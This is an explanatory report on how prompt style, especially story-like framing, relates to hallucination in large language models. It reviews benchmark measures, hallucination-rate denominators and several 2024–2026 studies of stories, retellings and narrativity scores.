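# How prompt style affects hallucination in large language models

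## What counts as hallucination and how its rate is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text on almost any subject. Some of that text is false or has no basis in the document a user gave them to work from. Researchers call this hallucination. How often it happens depends on the model, the subject and the prompt, which is the text a person types to get an answer. Prompt style means the wording and framing of that text, as distinct from the information it asks for. For example, "In what year did US regulators approve the first Ebola vaccine?" is a plain question, while "Tell me the story of how the first Ebola vaccine won approval" is a story-like prompt, and a good answer would probably contain the same date.

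Researchers have studied several aspects of prompt style, including tone, requests for step-by-step reasoning, and instructions to be brief or to admit ignorance. Few studies have directly tested whether story-like prompts make models hallucinate more, and the evidence is mixed. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers define hallucination differently and use different denominators to calculate its rate.

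### How wording reaches the answer

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, is therefore a product:

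P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor. It includes the user's message and, before that, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company or developer that runs the chatbot. Changing the wording of either can shift every probability that follows. Suppose a user asks where a certain farm was, and the model's training gave it only weak evidence of the location. Its probabilities may then be spread over several counties. Saying in the system prompt that "I don't know" is a welcome answer makes an answer that starts that way more likely, while asking for a vivid scene makes a named place more likely. Once a name is in the text, the rest of the answer continues from it. No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds join the sequence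 as more text.

The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes asking one chatbot the same simple arithmetic question a hundred times under identical conditions and getting mostly right answers, but some wrong ones. Comparing two wordings by one answer each therefore shows very little. A fair comparison needs many questions or many runs of each wording.

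### False, unsupported and invented

A hallucination is content that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by its source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the text the model received).

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a plain failure of factuality. The question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The sample wrong answer is Polk County, but the farm was in Faulkner County.

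In Cossio's example of unfaithfulness, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the agency rejected it. That claim is both false and unsupported by the article. A summary can also contain a claim that is true but unsupported, as it would if the article never named the manufacturer and the model added the right name from its training.

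In the opposite case, an output is faithful to its source but false. *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, by the software developer Simon Willison, gives an example from December 2024. Willison searched Google for "encanto 2" and got an AI-written overview of a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, directors and a release date. The overview had drawn on a wiki where fans post ideas for imaginary sequels. Some readers objected to calling this a hallucination, since the model had summarised its sources much as its designers intended. Willison agreed that it was not a classic case, but kept the word for the system as a whole because it made untrue statements about the world. The overview counts as a hallucination under the definition above.

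Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy whom Willison quotes, objected to so wide a definition in 2025. He complained that the term had become nearly worthless because people now applied it to any error or imperfect summary, when it had first described things made up out of nothing. This report calls the narrower idea fabrication, meaning hallucination in which a model invents a specific thing, such as a person, an event, a quotation, a reference or a software package. In May 2026, for example, the *New York Times* corrected an article that had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. In a starker example, Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a document of two blank pages, one white and one black, and it described a red maple leaf and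 the silhouette of a cat.

Licensed invention is made-up content that the user asked for or would expect. If someone requests a short story about a lighthouse keeper, the keeper's invented name is not a hallucination because it misleads nobody. Whether an invention is licensed depends on the request and the presentation. The plot of the *Encanto* sequel was licensed invention on the fan wiki, but the same text became a false report when it appeared at the top of a page of search results.

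It is hard to say what counts as hallucination when a user asks for a story about real events. If a user asks for the story of *Loveless v. Diehl*, most readers would accept an invented grey morning over the farm, and perhaps some invented dialogue across a fence. They would probably take the county, the acreage and the outcome of the case as fact. A witness's name or a judge's remark from the bench falls somewhere in between. The model writes all of these details in the same confident tone. If the user had supplied the court's opinion and asked for a retelling, even the grey morning would be unsupported by the source.

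The grading rule can therefore determine the result before any testing. If researchers count every unrecorded detail as hallucination, story-like prompts will do worse than plain questions almost by definition, because stories consist largely of such details. Excusing everything inside a story avoids this problem, but then Polk County would not count as a hallucination. It seems fairer to decide beforehand which facts a reader would rely on, and to check those facts in both the story and the plain answer. Researchers would still have to decide whether to count the judge's invented sentence.

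### Three denominators

The hallucination rate is a fraction, and studies differ in what they put underneath it.

Some evaluations define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes this approach in its legal benchmark. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, so inventing one precedent lowers the score as much as inventing ten.

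Other methods break an answer into separate factual claims, check each one and report the share that is false or unsupported. FActScore, one of the benchmarks in Cossio's survey, works this way. Counting claims suits long answers, because counting whole responses would treat a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout.

With short factual questions a third choice is available, which is to look only at the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Some of those it answered wrongly. On others it abstained, meaning that it declined to answer or replied that it did not know. The rate is the wrong answers as a share of this group. Suppose a researcher puts the same 100 questions to one model in two styles:

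| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 14% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 100% |

Style B gives more correct answers than style A, 65 to 60. In effect, it turns 30 abstentions into 5 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. The gap in hallucination rate between the styles is 25 percentage points if the denominator is all questions, and 75 points if it is the questions not answered correctly. Both measures are sound. The share of all questions is what a user would notice. The share of questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right one, and it can mislead anyone who reads it as an overall error rate. A model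 with 90 right answers, 10 wrong and no abstentions would also score 100% on this measure, although it makes no more errors than style A.

Length distorts comparisons in another way. If each claim in an answer has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, then an answer of ten claims has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of containing at least one error, and an answer of thirty claims has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, chance. A prompt that draws out longer answers, as a request for a story may, will therefore appear to increase hallucination in a study that counts responses containing any error, even if each claim is as reliable as before. Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people of the same name will get the birthplace, employer and age wrong together, and such clustering lowers the share of answers with any error. Longer answers are still more likely to contain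 an error, unless the claims in an answer are always either all true or all false.

On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was more accurate than the older o1 (59% versus 47%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (33% versus 16%). OpenAI, quoted by Willison, observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

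A formal definition of hallucination also exists, but it does not give a rate. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, as summarised by Cossio, treats truth as a function with exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates in this sense if, at every stage of its training, its output is wrong for at least one input. The paper constructs a truth function that differs from the model's output on at least one input, so no prompting technique can remove hallucination entirely. But one error in a billion answers would meet the definition, as would an honest "I don't know" wherever the function gives a different answer. The proof therefore does not show whether one prompt style produces more errors than another.

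### Where models stand

AA-Omniscience, the test that Jackson and colleagues introduced in November 2025, uses the questions not answered correctly as its denominator. The original version had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software, all hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answer. Models get no documents and no search tool. The formula is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

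The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. Style A above would score 50 and style B 30. Most older tests did not penalize wrong answers, which Artificial Analysis (2025) argued encourages models to guess.

The system prompt in AA-Omniscience is a choice of style. It tells the model to give only the answer, with no explanation, and to make clear when it doesn't know, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Every rate from the test was therefore measured with a prompt that invites the model to abstain. The test uses the same wording to compare different models, whereas a study of prompt style has to vary the wording and keep the model fixed.

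Another language model, the judge, compares each answer with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. For a question about the heating value of a kind of coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the answer counts as not attempted. The judge's instructions include some odd gradings. An answer of "1.5" is incorrect where the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library, though few people would call that a hallucination. Yet "1.75" is accepted for a height of 1.73 metres, in an example meant only to show that an answer may leave out the unit. Such slips matter little across thousands of short answers with a fixed reference, but they would matter more in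 a story, where the judge must also decide which details the user allowed the model to invent.

Artificial Analysis also commonly uses model judges in its other tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a data analysis test in which a numerical check can override the judge.

The newest figures are from 17 November 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum reasoning setting. A rate of 59% means that when GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about three times in five and otherwise mostly abstains. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

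Errors are much rarer as a share of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is between 4% and 5% of the whole test. The same calculation gives about 2% for Argon. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and 50% rate imply that it answered roughly 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Per hundred questions, that is about 7 more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones.

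A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Before the test was revised in October 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, most likely because it almost never tried to answer.

Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which can differ widely from the same model's results on other tests. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% at first and 2% later on launch day. The same model scored 50% on AA-Omniscience.

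## Experiments in which models retell facts as stories

Short-answer tests such as AA-Omniscience contain no stories. A simple way to study how storytelling changes facts is to give a model a text, ask it to retell the text as a story, and compare the two. Graders can then check every detail against the source, regardless of what the model learned about the subject in training. However, a model has less need to guess when the text supplies the facts than when it answers from memory, so the results may not apply to ordinary questions.

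### News articles retold by a narrator

In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), Park, Yang and Vaniushkina applied this method to 2,000 English-language news articles, on subjects from massacres to trade and sport. Three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrote the articles as summaries and as stories. Each story had one of twelve narrators, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a bereaved relative, a rescuer, a journalist or a neutral observer. The models declined 74 story requests, and Claude made 72 of these refusals. That left 1,923 articles for which the same model had written both a summary and a story.

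The story prompt specified about 200 words in the narrator's voice and emotional tone, beginning with the year and month of the event. It required the events to stay in order and included the instruction "do not invent facts". The next line called for a style "vivid enough to be illustrated in 4 storyboard images", a requirement left over from an earlier project. News reports seldom describe four scenes that could be drawn, so this requirement conflicts with the instruction not to invent facts.

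Of the three models, the two that had not written a text judged it. They looked for six kinds of distortion and, in stories, decided whether the narrator's viewpoint warranted each one. For example, a victim who tells the story may leave out things the victim could not have known, but no narrator may remove the person who did the harm. Summaries have no narrator, so every distortion in a summary counted as unwarranted.

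The table gives the share of texts in which a judge found an unwarranted distortion of each kind, averaged over the three judges. The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation between judges.

| Distortion | What it means | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented addition | A fact or evaluation that the article lacks | 41.7% ± 31.7 | 54.6% ± 26.2 |
| Missing agent | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 8.3% ± 6.8 |
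| Weakened cause | "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths" | 2.4% ± 1.3 | 16.9% ± 13.6 |
| Reversed roles | The perpetrator takes the victim's place | 0% | 1.2% ± 1.3 |
| Lost attribution | Something "police said" becomes plain fact | 44.9% ± 24.5 | 34.0% ± 13.8 |
| Omission | Important content disappears, beyond what the length requires | 43.7% ± 18.1 | 32.9% ± 16.1 |

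The share of invented additions, the category in the table closest to fabrication, rose by 13 points in the stories. But the three judges differed by far more than that. Their standard deviation on the summaries was 32 points, which means the strictest and most lenient judges were more than 50 points apart. A single judge could have produced the whole rise, so it suggests, but doesn't establish, that models invent more in stories.

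Missing agents and weakened causes were much rarer, but the result is firmer. Although the judges again differed in strictness, each found these distortions at least 3.4 times as often in stories as in summaries. Neither kind is fabrication. In a story, the sentence "the village burned" can be true but leave out who burned the village.

One example shows how small a change in wording can leave out the agent. An article from Cagliari, Italy, reported the arrest of a man who had persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. In GPT-5.4 mini's version, narrated by a neutral observer, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". Every verb in the passage is active and every clause has a subject, but the subject of the clause about the assault is the conversation instead of the man. Both judges marked the agent as missing.

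Stories did better than summaries in the last two rows of the table. For omissions, this is largely because of how the judges counted. They excused more than half of the omissions they found in stories, judging that the narrator would not have known or dwelt on the missing facts. If 32.9% is what remained, they must have found omissions in roughly two thirds of the stories or more, compared with 44% of the summaries. They could also excuse invented additions that described a narrator's feelings or general scenery. A reader who held the stories to their source in every detail would see a wider gap between stories and summaries than the table shows.

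Park and colleagues also compared the story and summary of each article for distortions of accountability (who did what to whom and why), a category that combined missing agents, weakened causes and reversed roles. For 661 articles, only one version contained such a distortion, and it was the story in 587 of them. Violent subjects do not explain the difference, because it also appeared for neutral events such as diplomacy and sport, where at least one judge found a distortion in 23.5% of stories and 6.0% of summaries. For the gravest events, the shares were 40.0% and 9.5%. When both judges had to agree, the overall shares fell to 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries, so distortions were much rarer but still far more common in stories.

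A separate audit checked the 1,445 stories about crimes, disasters and other harmful events for statements that contradicted the source article. Despite the instruction not to invent facts, 883 of them, about three in five, contained at least one such statement. The audit covered only stories, so it cannot show whether summaries would have done any better.

Park and colleagues were more interested in the 562 stories that passed. At least one judge found a distortion of accountability in 34% of them, which the researchers take as evidence that checking claims one by one misses this kind of error. Their reasoning is sound in principle, because a story can leave out who acted without saying anything false. How often such distortions occur is less certain, since both judges agreed on one in only 27 of the 562 stories.

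When a distortion concerned the perpetrator's responsibility and the judges could tell its direction, it reduced that responsibility in 67% of cases. Overall, the stories more often made it less clear that anyone had done anything than made the accused look worse. Stories narrated by the perpetrator had 165 distortions that reduced the blame and 72 that added to it. Neutral observers reduced blame even more consistently, at 35 to 2. Victims (65 to 58) and investigators (10 to 11) were nearly even. Only bereaved relatives clearly added blame more often than they reduced it, by 44 to 30.

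### What changed along with the story form

The story prompt required a vivid story with a set narrator, emotional tone, length and opening. Of these requirements, the summary prompt included only a length limit, and that limit was different. Any of these differences could have produced some of the gap between the two columns.

The choice of narrator probably accounts for a good part of the distortion. Park and colleagues gave each of the twelve narrators about the same number of articles, yet of the 845 unwarranted distortions that concerned a perpetrator's responsibility, 239 came from stories told by perpetrators and 42 from stories told by neutral observers. Some of that gap may arise because perpetrators' stories contain more about the perpetrator. Still, if the story form alone were responsible, the counts for different narrators should have been closer. *Linear representations in language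 models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish the narrator's role from the story form. It reports that a model's internal representations of what is factual shifted much less after explicit stories than after conversations in which the model had played a role.

The stories were also shorter, averaging 194 words against 304 for the summaries. A shorter text has less room for invented additions, so the stories should have had an advantage there, but their length may have put them at a disadvantage in preserving causes and agents. The summaries were meant to be 55% as long as their articles, which suggests that the average article had around 550 words and the average story was about a third of that length. Writers who cut a text that much tend to drop connecting words such as "because", so some of the weakened causes may come from compression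 alone. A better-controlled design would vary one thing at a time, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) did when it changed only the requested length of biographies and descriptions.

Some of the study's measurements do not depend on a judge's opinion. Park and colleagues used a program to pick out dates, places and words for the means used to do something, then checked which also appeared in the source. In the stories, 66% of the time expressions were new, against 12% in the summaries. This difference may overstate how much the stories invented, because the opening date that the prompt required could account for most of their new time expressions. At the measured density, a story of 194 words contains about 1.8 time expressions. One of those is presumably the required year and month, in a numerical format that the article may never have used.

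Place names are a cleaner test, because the prompt did not ask for any. About the same share of place names were new in the stories (16%) as in the summaries (15%), and the stories named fewer places overall. If the demand for vivid scenes had made the models set events in invented towns, the stories should have had a clearly higher share of new place names.

The program also miscounts paraphrases as new content because it matches strings of characters. By its count, 63% of the words for means and instruments in the summaries did not come from the article, but it is very unlikely that all of them were invented. The figure for the stories was 76%. At most, these figures suggest that the stories' wording differed more from the source than the summaries' wording did.

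### When a metaphor counts as an error

The judges disagreed over invented additions because stories are allowed some invention. Argese, Lisena and Troncy (*Hallucination or Creativity*, 2026) ran into this problem while building a system that turns scientific papers into stories for non-experts. To find an automatic check for hallucination, they tried six methods on the same stories and reviewed the results by hand.

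Most of the methods could not tell a helpful comparison from a false statement. One detector searched for the story's names, acronyms and numbers in the most similar sentences of the paper. When a story likened an image-analysis system named HERMES to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods, the detector flagged the comparison as hallucination because the paper did not mention the god. It missed a factual error in the same story, where the model had misread the abbreviation FM, which stood for "foundation model", as "flash memory". Making the detector more lenient would have let through more such errors, and making it stricter would have flagged more helpful comparisons. Argese and colleagues found no setting that worked reliably.

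MIRAGE, a published library of detection tools, rewrites a passage several times and treats ideas that change or vanish between versions as hallucinated. It flagged explanatory metaphors and everyday words that replaced technical terms. A language model acting as judge did somewhat better, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with human readers but marked harmless background as hallucinated if the paper had not mentioned it. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, missed invented affiliations and marked names as invented even though they appeared in the paper.

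In the end they kept one of the simplest methods, which checks whether the people and organisations in the story also appear in the paper. It ignores metaphors and catches invented authors, but it cannot catch a wrong scientific claim. They gave it only a tenth of the weight in their overall score. They compared the detectors by reading examples and gave no error rates. Even so, they found a bias that any study of story-like prompts has to deal with. Stories contain more comparisons and more background than summaries do, so a detector that flags these will report more hallucination in stories even if both are equally accurate.

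Park and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling their judges that a story could add feelings and general scenery, but not new facts about the event. The judges evidently applied this rule differently, and so did people. Three authors independently relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed. In 18 of these, the judges had agreed that there was a distortion but disagreed about whether the narrator warranted it. The three authors were unanimous on only two of those 18, and their agreement was slightly worse than chance. One considered 15 of the distortions warranted, while another accepted only two. These cases were hard because they were chosen from the judges' disagreements, but they suggest that better judges would not resolve the problem, since even the people who wrote the rules could not agree on how to apply them.

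### One event in eleven forms

The retelling experiments give the model the facts. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) instead gave their models no reference account, so the answers had to come largely from what the models had learned in training. They collected 500 contested events, most from the twentieth century, such as the Holocaust and the Soviet campaigns against Jews under Stalin. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, meaning a distorted version that a government or political movement has promoted. Another model then turned each event into eleven requests, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a social media post.

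Five mostly mid-sized models answered all of them. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The share of answers that failed ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

The form of the request substantially affected the failure rate. Failures were most frequent in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least frequent in fact checks, records in a fixed data format and textbook chapters. Plain questions fell in between.

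None of the eleven forms is a full story, but their accuracy ranking does not fit the idea that narrative writing itself causes errors. The textbook chapter was among the most accurate forms, although it left the most room for connected narrative and, as the longest form at 700 to 1,000 words, the most opportunities for mistakes. But its prompt asked for references, which may have helped.

Brevity explains part of the ranking. The judges failed answers that left out the core of an atrocity or described it in euphemisms, and a post of 280 characters or a label of 80 words can easily do so for lack of space. But the speech, at 350 to 400 words, was about as long as the newspaper article and the policy brief, and neither of those was in the worst group. The speech's purpose seems a more likely explanation for its result. A memorial speech is supposed to honour and console, so a model writing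 one may soften the events.

The high rate for debate arguments is partly due to the grading rule. The prompt asked for one paragraph on each side of a disputed claim, but the judges failed answers that did not then endorse the factual side, so a model could fail even if it did exactly what the user had asked.

Softening and omission were the most common problem for most models, followed by treating both accounts as equally valid, and most of the failures the judges found were again something other than invention. The judges graded the failed answers on a four-point scale, and the worst grade, for presenting the revisionist account as true, made up 0.8% to 4.2% of the grades, depending on the model. For Mistral-7B, which had the worst record, that is a little over 1% of all its answers. As with the news stories, the form most clearly affects what a text leaves out and how firmly it assigns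 blame.

Ortu and colleagues give one striking example of fabrication. They asked a model for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. They meant the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals. The model instead described a dam that burst on 24 August on the "Nyadverka River" and killed hundreds of people. However, the request did not name the disaster or the place, and an equally vague plain question might have produced the same fabrication. A model also wrote all the prompts, so the eleven versions of an event may differ in how much information they contain as well as in style.

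In a second round, the prompts openly asked for the revisionist account, for instance as a patriotic perspective or a defence against false accusations. The failure rate rose to between 81% and 97%. Many of those answers did what the prompt asked, so they are weak evidence about hallucination. The results still suggest that a prompt's viewpoint can matter far more than the kind of document it requests, which fits the differences between narrators in the news experiment.

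The grading was reasonably sound. Five people also graded 30 of the answers, and their majority verdict matched that of the judges 86% of the time. Neither the graders nor the authors who wrote the reference accounts were historians.

### Asking models to fill gaps in the record

A user who asks a model for the story of a poorly documented life is in effect asking it to guess some parts. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) tested how good such guesses are. The title adapts "critical fabulation", the historian Saidiya Hartman's term for careful speculation about people left out of the archives, such as enslaved women. The researchers assembled timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing and interviews, much of it unpublished. They then hid one event in a timeline and asked a model to supply it from the others.

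A program counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the true event, using a threshold set to match one history student's judgements. Even by this lenient standard, most models scored below 50%. The best result was 59.7%, from GPT-5-chat with a hint about the type of event. Models did best on the positions people had held and worst on what people had thought.

Sui and colleagues repeated the experiment with six extra prompt templates, taken from earlier work, that tend to make models hallucinate or answer more creatively. The results were mixed, although they conclude that such prompts reliably improve the guesses. A template called Null-Shot raised the scores of 14 of the 18 models in the version without hints, usually by a few points. One based on HaluEval, a test set of deliberately produced hallucinations, lowered the scores of all 18. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from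 42.6% to 17.2%.

Every prompt in the experiment required a guess, so the models had permission to invent whenever they answered wrongly, and the experiment did not test whether they would admit that they did not know. The results show that encouraging a model to invent can make its guesses more or less accurate. Models can also invent very freely when they lack facts. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), models wrote 366 first-person anecdotes about Renze's life, and an AI grader could confirm only 12 of them, though the models had almost no facts about Renze to work from.

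### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly tests the claim about story-like prompts. Researchers would need to ask the same model a large set of factual questions, each both plainly and inside a story, without supplying source text, and compare how often it fabricated. As of early December 2026, no such experiment appears to have been published. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) disables a model's internal representations of narrative and measures whether the model then prefers truthful text to hallucinated text. This changes the model instead of the prompt, and it doesn't measure what the model writes on its own.

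The direct test would be easy to run but awkward to design. If a model is asked directly which county the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* was in, its answer is right, wrong or an abstention, but a story about the case might never mention the county. The prompt would have to require that detail without turning back into a plain question, and still let the model say that it did not know. Stories seldom have a natural place for such an admission, which may itself be one way they encourage fabrication.

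The closest evidence on this comparison comes from a study of fiction. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories set in different parts of India and asked 108 people who knew the regions and languages to mark the errors. The models were free to invent characters, but the stories also made checkable claims about real places and customs. One story placed a statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground in Manipur, but the statue is at the Khongjom War Memorial. The readers found problems in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story, although their categories included clichés and bad grammar as well as factual errors.

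Bhagat and colleagues then turned the errors into separate questions, such as where in Manipur the statue is. The models answered 77% of the English questions correctly. Individual models scored between 71% and 87% even on English questions drawn from their own errors. The researchers conclude that the models often had the right information but failed to use it when they wrote a story.

That is the best available evidence that a model can get a fact wrong in a story and right in a plain answer. It does not show that stories cause more errors overall, because all the questions were based on errors in stories. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it will correct some of its errors when asked again in any form. A second story might have given the statue's position correctly too. The questions were also easier than the original task in some respects. Over 40% of the English ones were multiple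 choice or true-or-false, and each question directed the model to a single detail that the story had mentioned in passing. A fair comparison would also collect errors from plain answers and count how many disappeared when the model told a story.

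## Whether hallucinated answers read more like stories

Bhagat and colleagues looked for errors in stories. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) instead measured the narrativity of chat replies, meaning how much each reads like a story, using replies that other researchers had already sorted into hallucinated and truthful ones. The hallucinated replies scored higher on average in all three datasets. The claim that hallucination and storytelling are linked comes largely from this result.

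### How a program scores narrativity

The scores came from a classifier, a small language model trained to sort texts into categories. Its training data was 502 Reddit posts and comments that Antoniak, Mire and colleagues assembled for *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (2023). They had marked which texts contained a story, defined as a sequence of events involving one or more people. Two connected events were enough, so a student who mentions starting a degree in computer science and then switching to another department has told a story.

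The classifier gives each new text a probability that it contains a story, and Sui and colleagues used this probability as the narrativity score. A score of 0.6 means the classifier estimates a 60% chance that the text contains a story, not that 60% of the text is narrative. Sui and colleagues trained several such classifiers. Given one Reddit text with a story and one without, these classifiers scored the text with the story higher about 84% of the time.

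Chat replies are harder to classify. The Reddit texts ran from 100 to 500 tokens, while the replies in one of the three datasets average about 20. Sui and colleagues chose the classifier whose labels for dialogue looked best to them and checked its output by hand, but gave no accuracy figure for dialogue.

### The scores

| Dataset | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
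|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and three older dialogue systems | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on instruction | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

In FaithDial and BEGIN, the gap in scores between hallucinated and truthful replies is about 0.10, or roughly half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random hallucinated FaithDial reply will score higher than a random truthful one about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. For HaluEval the figure is 53%, and the cutoff for the most story-like quarter of replies is slightly higher for truthful replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759).

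Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a reply carries a hallucination label from its narrativity score. Partly hallucinated replies counted as hallucinated. The result was

P(hallucination) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity))

The predicted probability is 66.7% at FaithDial's truthful mean of 0.518 (exponent −0.695) and 68.1% at its hallucinated mean of 0.620 (exponent −0.759), a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest would raise the probability only from 59% to 73%.

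The slope is highly statistically significant because 43,842 replies are enough to distinguish even a very weak relationship from chance. Adding the narrativity score to the model improves its fit, measured by log-likelihood, by only about 0.2%. The predictions stay close to 68% because 68% of the replies in the pool had a hallucination label. That share depends on how the datasets were put together and doesn't measure how often chatbots hallucinate.

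The regression probably understates the relationship in FaithDial, though. Sui and colleagues say it covers FaithDial and BEGIN, but 43,842 is exactly the number of replies in all three datasets. HaluEval's 20,000 replies must therefore have flattened the slope, since its hallucinated and other replies scored almost the same. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests a slope of nearly 3 for FaithDial alone. The same step from 0.518 to 0.620 would then raise the probability from about 85% to 88%, which is still a small change.

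### Who wrote the hallucinations

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) uses replies written by people, not by a language model. It takes them from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers using a sentence from Wikipedia. Paid workers checked the wizards' replies for hallucinations and rewrote the faulty ones. In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The Wikipedia sentence only defines surfing, but the wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf". The workers marked the reply as partly hallucinated and replaced it with one explaining that a bot cannot surf.

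The labels follow a scheme used in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), which counts personal opinions and experiences as hallucination if the supplied text does not contain them, whether or not they are true. Such remarks made up about half of the hallucinations in a sample from Wizard of Wikipedia. Antoniak and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "me" were much more common in stories than in other Reddit texts. Text in which people talk about themselves may therefore be more likely both to be labelled as hallucination and to score high on narrativity. That alone could produce a gap in narrativity between hallucinated and other answers, even if storytelling were unrelated to factual errors.

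The truthful group in FaithDial is also unusual, because Sui and colleagues used only replies that the workers had edited, 21,445 in all. The workers were told to edit a truthful reply only if it was vague, like "That's nice", or did not respond properly to the other person. The sample therefore left out roughly 3,900 replies that needed no editing, which would have been the best examples of truthful answers. Since a vague pleasantry cannot tell a story, the truthful mean of 0.518 may be lower than it would be for good answers.

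BEGIN has the same rule about personal remarks. It mixes human replies with those of GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, three systems from 2019 to 2021 that were far weaker than current chatbots. Differences between the systems may account for some of the gap. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues found full or partial hallucination in 81% of GPT-2's replies and 36% of CTRL's. CTRL was trained to avoid pronouns and stay close to its source, and it often copied large pieces of Wikipedia. Its replies would make the truthful group look less like stories simply because they resemble encyclopedia text.

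A language model wrote HaluEval's false replies, but only because researchers asked it to. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a conversation, the true reply and some background facts, and told it to write a reply that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". In 8,330 of 10,000 cases, the method was to swap one name for a similar one. The example in the instructions changes the director of *The Dark Knight* from Christopher Nolan to Steven Spielberg and changes nothing else. Such a swap barely affects how much the text reads like a story, which probably explains why HaluEval's gap is so small.

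Across the three datasets, 29,851 replies had a full or partial hallucination label. People wrote the 62% that came from FaithDial, and ChatGPT wrote another third after being asked to hallucinate. Only the remaining 4%, from BEGIN, could include hallucinations that a model produced without being asked to, and people wrote some of that 4%.

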